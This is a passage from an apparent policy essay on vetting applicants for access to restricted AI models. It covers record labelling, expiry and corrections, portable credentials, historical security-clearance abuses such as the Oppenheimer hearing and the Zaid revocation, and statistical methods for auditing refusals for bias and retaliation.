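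In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court limited who can sue under the Act over false records. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report suggested that he was on a Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Court held that the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false alerts, but the other 6,332 could not, because alerts that nobody outside the company had seen had not harmed them. An applicant whom a developer refused because of a false record could at least point to the refusal as a harm.

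### Rules for each record

A developer could avoid many of these problems by following four rules.

Whoever stores a report should always keep the intake form answers attached to it as a label of its source. If the developer sends the allegation to anyone, the label should go with it. American officials received a police conclusion about Maher Arar with no label showing that officers had only seen him meet a suspect.

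**Each report should have an expiry date.** When the date arrives, the office should stop using the report unless the originator confirms it. A warning about a suspicious login might last three months and an allegation of selling attack tools a year. The developer could then seal the record so only auditors and appeal officers could open it, and delete it once those officials no longer needed it. If the office keeps a classifier's flag, it should keep the conversation that triggered the flag for just as long.

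European law already limits how long private companies can rely on some old information. The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA could not keep records of people's release from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. SCHUFA had kept them for three years, and the register for six months.

**Corrections should go to every recipient.** The developer needs a list of everyone who received the report, and should ask each of them to confirm that they have corrected their copy and reconsidered any decision based on it. The GDPR requires companies to notify recipients of a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The American Act requires the reporting firm to notify past recipients only if the person asks, and only those who received the report within the past six months in most cases, or two years for reports to employers.

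**Developers should not refuse an applicant only because another company did.** The other company may have refused because the applicant was dangerous, or because they lacked a certificate or lived in the wrong region. If a second developer copies that refusal, it adds no evidence that the applicant is dangerous.

Under the last rule, a dangerous applicant can try one developer after another. In the earlier invented example, 60% of dangerous applicants and 1% of harmless ones have an adverse report. If six developers receive reports independently at these rates, and each refuses everyone on whom it has a report, a dangerous person who applies to all six has a 95% chance of getting in somewhere. A shared blacklist would reduce that chance to 0.4%. But it would also shut about 585 of the 9,990 harmless applicants out of all six companies, and fewer than 2% of the people on it would be dangerous.

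Developers can get much of the benefit by sharing the evidence promptly and each checking it themselves. In an emergency, such as a warning that a user launched an attack yesterday, a developer that receives the warning could suspend the account for a few days while it asks for the logs.

Marsh's record might look like this after his appeal:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Supplied password-stealing software to a criminal, early 2025 |
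| Source | Government agency, citing an informant; developer has not seen the basis |
| Result of checks | Licence shows a lawful sale to a company in Riga, which confirmed it by phone |
| Status | Not to be used against the firm without new evidence |
| Expiry | 12 April 2027; sealed until then for audit |
| Sent to | One other developer, 20 October 2026 |
| Correction | Sent 3 December 2026; recipient confirmed and reopened its decision |

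### Portable credentials

Developers could also share proof that somebody has passed a check, instead of sharing suspicions. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype for biology, built at a hackathon in April 2026. An issuer reviews a researcher once and signs a digital credential stating what kinds of work it has approved. The researcher can show the credential to an AI company or a firm that makes DNA. The recipient sees a pseudonym, the approved work and an expiry date, but not the researcher's file.

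Before accepting a credential, the company's software checks that a trusted issuer signed it, that it hasn't expired, that it covers the request and that it belongs to the person presenting it. The software also checks a list of revoked credentials, and refuses access if it can't get a copy less than five minutes old. The company can still apply its own rules and send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

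The prototype passed all its tests, including 22 credential checks and tests of eight imaginary applicants, among them an independent researcher and someone with inconsistent claims. Chew says these tests show only that the software follows its rules. They used invented data and a simulated proof of ownership, so they can't show whether an issuer would judge real applicants correctly.

A credential and a blacklist fail in different ways:

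| What happens | Shared blacklist | Portable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misjudges a harmless applicant | Every member refuses the applicant | Other companies can still do their own review |
| Someone misjudges a dangerous applicant | Other members still do their own review | Every company that trusts the credential may admit the applicant |
| Evidence of misuse emerges | Members add the name | The issuer revokes the credential everywhere within minutes |
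| The evidence turns out to be false | Each member has to correct its copy | The issuer can restore access everywhere at once |

Suppose Marsh had a credential and the agency told one developer about Keyhook. That developer could refuse him, but the others would still accept the credential, which would be right if he were innocent but dangerous otherwise. If the agency told the issuer instead and the issuer revoked the credential, Marsh would lose access at every company at once. The revocation list would then work as a blacklist, and he would need a gist and an appeal from the issuer as much as from a developer.

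Companies would also have to treat a missing credential as neutral, or people whom no issuer had reviewed would be shut out too. Chew acknowledges that a credential can't prevent a holder from changing sides or acting under coercion.

Credentials seem best suited to facts that don't change much between companies, such as identity, qualifications and employment. OpenAI and Anthropic already use the same company, Persona, to verify applicants, but applicants must complete each developer's process separately. A shared credential could spare them some of that work and still leave each developer to judge any allegations for itself.

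## Detecting political, discriminatory and commercial abuse

Corrections, expiry dates and appeals mostly deal with honest mistakes. But someone can also deliberately use secret vetting to exclude a critic, a rival or someone from a group they distrust. The file may look the same in either case, because they can usually find something true to put in it.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and in 1949 he opposed a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, had supported that effort and disliked Oppenheimer. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and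 relatives from before and during the war. The commission had known about most of this in 1947, when it reviewed his file and kept him on. The new charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954 and voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, though it accepted that he was loyal. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his clearance was due to expire.

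The two sides did not have access to the same documents. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not join them. *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay published that year, describes how the defence had to present its case first, without knowing exactly what evidence might follow. Robb could produce documents without warning, including some from Oppenheimer's government files. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), shows that Robb also told the board he would not name his witnesses in advance unless it ordered him to. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, and it gave Strauss accounts of Oppenheimer's discussions with his lawyers.

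Garrison had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when the board discussed secret material. How far the commission was responsible for this is disputed. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, a historian's source notes, cite a colleague's recollection that one of the defence lawyers opposed seeking clearance on principle and probably expected a refusal.

In its decision, the Atomic Energy Commission defended the hearing by pointing out that Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. But the most damaging evidence came from a transcript. In 1943 army officers had secretly recorded Oppenheimer talking about an approach from a friend with Soviet contacts. Robb questioned him about the transcript before the defence had seen it, and Oppenheimer admitted that he had made up the story he told the officers.

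The secret file on J. Robert Oppenheimer did contain something serious, and a fair board might also have refused him clearance. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against him because the process had been unfair and had broken the Atomic Energy Commission's own rules. She did not hold a new hearing on whether he had been a security risk.

An auditor in 1954 could have found grounds for suspicion without settling that question, because the commission had already weighed most of the allegations and approved him. When a second review covers old facts, an auditor should ask what is new, who asked for the review and whether that person was in a dispute with the subject. In 1954, the answers would have included the hydrogen bomb and Strauss.

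### The clearance revocations of 2025

On 22 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of people he named. They included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). That August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials.

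Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers and had held a clearance for more than 20 years, was on the March list. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reports that the order covered 14 others. Zaid sued over the order, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali recounted the events in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). In 2019 Zaid represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump called him a "sleazeball" at a rally. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance.

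The government agreed that it had given Zaid none of the usual procedure. Judge Ali found that no agency had assessed him individually, and that on the evidence so far the government's only interest was "retribution" because Zaid had represented its opponents. Under *Egan*, courts can't second-guess an official's judgement that someone is a security risk. Ali held that they can still review how the decision was made, and that nobody had made such a judgement about Zaid. He issued a preliminary injunction that restored Zaid's clearance. It does not cover anybody else on the list, although other judges in the same court have blocked similar orders against law firms.

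The government appealed in January 2026. It argued in its brief that the Constitution lets the president decide whom to trust with secrets and that courts have no standard for judging such decisions (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*). The appeals court heard argument on 14 May, when a government lawyer said that a president could revoke a clearance over race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review this (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). After the argument, Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* listed the case as awaiting decision, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

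This case was unusually easy to detect because the president had attacked Zaid in public, the order was public, and nobody had written the kind of assessment that normally precedes a revocation. A more careful official would have had somebody compile a file first. The government said it would obey the injunction during the appeal, but that agencies might try to revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. A court would find it harder to intervene in a second revocation, because it could not second-guess the official judgement behind it.

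An access programme should keep dated records of when a review began, who requested it and when the reviewer first wrote down a reason. An assessment dated after the decision, or ordered the day after a lawsuit, is a possible sign of abuse.

### Gay employees and the blackmail argument

President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of April 1953 set security standards for all federal employees and listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for considering someone a security risk. Agencies used it to dismiss gay men and lesbians or force them to resign, and thousands lost their jobs over the following decades.

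Officials justified this mainly by saying that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees. A 1950 Senate investigation had relied mainly on the example of Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War. Historians doubt that blackmail was his motive. In 1957 a Navy board found no sound evidence that gay people were a greater security risk than others, but the Navy kept the report secret for about two decades. The Pentagon research centre PERSEREC later counted six gay people among 117 Americans known to have spied since 1945. Like the other spies, they acted mainly out of resentment or for money.

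The blackmail argument was also partly circular. Gay employees were easier to blackmail because the rule meant they would lose their jobs if exposed. In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 barred agencies from inferring a risk solely from sexual orientation.

This discrimination was a published ground for refusal, and reviewers who applied it were following the rules, so comparing reviewers with one another would have revealed nothing. A request for evidence that the ground predicted harm would have exposed it, and the Navy board made that request after four years. A developer should look for the same evidence for each of its own grounds. For example, if it refuses freelancers who have worked for foreign governments, on the theory that those governments could put pressure on them, it should check whether such freelancers have misused its models more often than others.

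### Racial bias in clearance decisions

A neutral ground for refusing access can also affect some groups more than others. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, a RAND study (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022), examines how this might happen to Black Americans. Debts, drug offences and criminal records count against an applicant and reflect wider differences in wealth and policing. Reviewers may also favour people like themselves, look for evidence that confirms a first impression, or judge an individual by the average of their group.

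Piquado and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens. The clearance process collects no data on race, and the government would have had to combine its hiring and clearance records to find out. They recommended collecting the data and having someone independent review a sample of applications. In a later RAND study, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, Beaghley, Paige and colleagues (2023) pointed out that investigators can often infer an applicant's race from other documents even when the form leaves it off. They suggested asking applicants to volunteer demographic details for use by analysts who play no part in the decisions.

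The Navy has compared security clearance decisions for its own people by race, gender and country of birth. Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023), in *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON’s Personnel Security*, used social security numbers to match personnel records with clearance records for 976,858 sailors, marines, civilians and contractors. They believed it was the first such study of any federal vetting programme. Among those who had a decision between 2017 and 2019, the government denied or revoked the clearances of 0.5% of Black personnel and the same share of white personnel. Results were also almost identical for men and women, and for service members born in countries with a high risk of terrorism and those born elsewhere.

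One comparison did show that American Indian and Alaska Native women had more negative outcomes of some kind than white women. But Lo and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance even if the groups were treated alike. An auditor who tests 40 nationalities should expect about two false alarms and check any apparent differences against the next year's data.

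The Navy's results are good evidence against large racial differences in final decisions, but weaker evidence about the earlier stages. The study covered people already in the Defense Department's records, so it may have missed candidates who gave up or never got an offer. It did not examine whether some groups waited longer or had to answer particular kinds of allegation more often, and Lo and colleagues recommended studying both. A freelance tester could lose as much business from an unexplained six-month delay as from a refusal.

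### False reports by colleagues

Wilfred Rattigan, a Black FBI agent of Jamaican descent who had converted to Islam, was the bureau's main contact with Saudi intelligence at the US embassy in Riyadh. In October 2001 he accused three supervisors in Washington of discriminating against him. The next month one of the three sent another agent, Donovan Leighton, to Riyadh for three weeks. Leighton came back with suspicions about Rattigan. Another of the accused supervisors, Michael Pyszczymuka, told Leighton to put his suspicions in a memo and forwarded it to the FBI's Security Division.

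Leighton alleged that Rattigan sometimes wore Saudi clothes the Saudi service had given him, and that Saudi colleagues were trying to find him a wife. He wrote that Rattigan had been hard to reach during a pilgrimage to Mecca, had kept temporary staff away from the Saudi service and had neglected the investigation of the September 11 attacks. He also described wild parties with female "nurses", a word he thought might mean prostitutes. The Security Division investigated, found the concerns uncorroborated and unfounded, and let Rattigan keep his clearance.

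Rattigan sued for retaliation, and a jury awarded him $300,000. An appeals court threw out the award because the jury had been invited to second-guess the Security Division. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit then considered whether an employee could ever sue over a colleague's report. The government argued that the threat of lawsuits would deter people from passing on rumours and half-formed doubts, which investigators need. The court largely agreed, but saw no value in protecting lies. It let Rattigan continue only if he could show that someone with a motive to retaliate had reported information they knew was false.

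Rattigan could not prove that anyone had knowingly reported false information in retaliation. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that the same person must have had both the retaliatory motive and the knowledge that the information was false. Leighton had no known reason to retaliate when he raised his concerns, and Pyszczymuka had no first-hand knowledge of Riyadh. Pyszczymuka's assistant had warned him that parts of the first draft were "inflammatory and unsupported in fact", but the court did not treat his failure to remove every weak claim as lying. Rattigan admitted the facts behind four of the six allegations, and presenting true facts misleadingly did not count as knowingly reporting false information.

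Blaisdell, in *Title VII Challenges to Security Clearance Referrals*, describes even this narrow opening as an exception to a nearly unbroken line of cases in which courts dismissed challenges to the clearance process.

The standard makes sense for deciding who should pay damages, because honest informants need protection, but it would be a poor test of whether to trust a report. The memo's subject had just accused the supervisor who forwarded it of discrimination, and a reviewer can notice that without proving that anyone lied. The intake form should include that dispute, and somebody with no part in it should check the facts. If a rival testing firm had reported Daniel Marsh, the developer could likewise leave an honest mistake unpunished but stop accepting reports from the firm if it had knowingly made one up.

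### Conflicts of interest in AI access

Public argument over the developers' power began soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, objected to relying on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it, not only Anthropic's chosen partners. Some analysts saw the restriction as marketing. The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, though its researchers had first shown the models which code to examine.

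Axios reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It said selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most powerful models while they considered going public.

Anthropic answered that defenders needed time to fix their software before attackers got similar tools. It also said that briefing the US government had been a "priority from the start". Both companies have since published tiers and application requirements. This makes favouritism harder, because a refused firm can check its application against the requirements. Favouritism is still possible, though, while terms like "risk considerations" and "sole discretion" give the companies so much latitude.

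There is no public evidence that either company refused an applicant to hurt a competitor or silence a critic, but the incentives exist. Anthropic sells a product that scans code for flaws, and it also decides which testing firms may use its best model to find flaws for their own customers. A developer may also have to judge an application from a researcher who has embarrassed it by publishing a way round its safeguards. That researcher's account will probably contain many flagged conversations, so a reviewer could refuse the researcher on grounds that look sound. Favouritism can also lead to wrongful approvals, for instance if a large customer is approved on weaker evidence than a small firm would need.

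A government could object to a company because it is quarrelling with the company's home country, or favor companies that support it. The White House's objection to SK Telecom may have had a sound basis, but outsiders cannot check it. In June, officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies regain access to Mythos before others. An auditor would want to know how officials chose them.

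The American government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. During that dispute, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). In September a divided appeals court ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain on security grounds (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The two sides have been in court while Anthropic relies on the government's help to review applicants for its highest tier. That is a good reason to have somebody else check the results, although none of this suggests that officials have made false reports about Anthropic's customers.

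Some precautions take little effort. Staff who sell or build products that compete with an applicant's should not see the application or take part in the decision. If an applicant competes with the developer, is suing it or has criticised it publicly, an outside reviewer should confirm any refusal. These cases will be few enough for the auditor to read every one.

### Comparing refusal rates

For larger groups, an auditor can start by comparing refusal rates. Suppose a developer refuses 60 of 2,000 applicants from group A, or 3%, and 36 of 400 from group B, or 9%. The auditor should first ask whether chance could explain the gap. If both groups really had the same refusal rate, the best estimate of it would be 96 refusals out of 2,400, or 4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two groups would typically vary by luck, is then

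√(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/2,000 + 1/400)) = 0.0107

or about 1.1 percentage points. The actual gap of 6 points is 5.6 times as large, and luck would almost never produce that.

The gap is therefore real, but it may have an innocent cause. The table divides the same applicants by the tier they applied for.

| Tier | Group A refused | Group B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 35 of 1,750 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
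| Advanced | 25 of 250 (10%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| Both | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |

Within each tier, the developer refused both groups at the same rate. Group B has a higher overall refusal rate because seven-eighths of its members applied for the advanced tier, where refusals are more common. Groups might also differ in how many applicants lack documents or in how many are dangerous.

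The auditor has to be careful about what to adjust for. Suppose the gap had remained within each tier but disappeared once the auditor compared only applicants with the same number of adverse reports. That result would not clear the developer if an agency watches group B more closely and reports more of its harmless members, because the adjustment would then hide the unfairness the auditor is looking for. Equal refusal rates can also mislead, since a group with unusually strong applicants should have a lower rate than others.

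Developers can already make this comparison for nationality, because applicants show government identity documents. For race or religion, they would need something like the voluntary survey that Beaghley and colleagues proposed, with the answers hidden from reviewers.

### Paired test files

An auditor can test whether reviewers themselves treat groups differently by giving them files that are identical except for one detail. One version might describe a tester from Canada and the other a tester from Malaysia, with the same certificates, references and vague warning from an agency. Other pairs could differ only in whether the applicant works for a rival AI company or once criticised the developer. The auditor should give the two versions to different reviewers, so that nobody notices the pair, and choose at random who gets which version.

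Suppose the auditor tests 200 pairs of borderline files. In 172 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 22, the reviewers refuse only the group B version, and in 6, only the group A version. If group made no difference, the 28 mismatched pairs would split about 14 to 14. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. Since nothing else in the files differed, the auditor can conclude that the group label changed some decisions. The auditor couldn't learn this from refusal rates, because real applicants differ in many ways at once.

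The test measures the size of the effect only for files like those the auditor used. Here the label added 8 percentage points to the refusal rate for borderline files, and it would probably matter less in clear cases. Whether the effect is improper also depends on the rules. Anthropic's list of factors from October included the risk that a state could compel a company to hand over access, so some difference between countries might follow from a stated policy. The auditor should check whether reviewers applied that policy to the countries it was meant for or to anyone with a foreign name.

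Fake applicants can't easily pass a passport check, so the auditor would have to add the test files after identity verification, with the company's permission. Adapting old applications would also help, because a reviewer who looks up an invented firm will find no trace of it. The auditor must keep test files away from outside agencies, or a fictitious suspect could end up in an agency's database.

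Even if the test finds no difference in how reviewers treat the paired files, the reports they receive may be biased. Both files in a pair contain the same report by design, so the test cannot detect whether an agency reports harmless people from one group more often.

### Hit rates and timing

To check the originators, the auditor can calculate each one's *hit rate*, the share of its reports that later investigation confirms. Suppose a security company has sent a developer 30 reports, and investigation confirms 9 of the 18 about firms it doesn't compete with but only 1 of the 12 about its direct competitors. If both kinds of report were equally reliable, there would be only about a 2% chance of confirming so few of the reports about competitors. The company may be reporting competitors on weaker evidence, perhaps without realising it, and the reviewer should give those reports less weight.

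Reports that nobody can check should go in a separate column, because counting them as false would penalise agencies that protect their sources, and counting them as true would reward vagueness. The auditor also needs to know exactly what each investigation confirmed. Universities confirmed most of the NIH letters, for example, but usually found only that researchers had failed to disclose foreign ties. A high hit rate is no evidence about people the originator never looked at. If NIH had examined researchers with undeclared posts in Europe as closely as those it wrote about, it might have had just as many cases confirmed. The remedy is to investigate a random sample of applicants without reports as thoroughly as those with them.

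Timing is the best test for retaliation against individuals, who are usually too few for a comparison of rates. The auditor compares the dates of lawsuits, complaints, critical articles and contract disputes with the dates when reports arrived and reviews began. Suppose a developer normally withdraws access from 2% of users a month, but withdraws it from 6 of 50 users within a month of their criticising it publicly. The normal rate would predict 1, and 6 or more would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

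There could still be an innocent explanation. A user who has just received a warning may complain about it publicly, in which case the review came before the criticism. Security researchers who publish attacks on a model will also trigger more alerts than other users. So the auditor should read the six files and look for users who did the same things but published nothing and kept their access.
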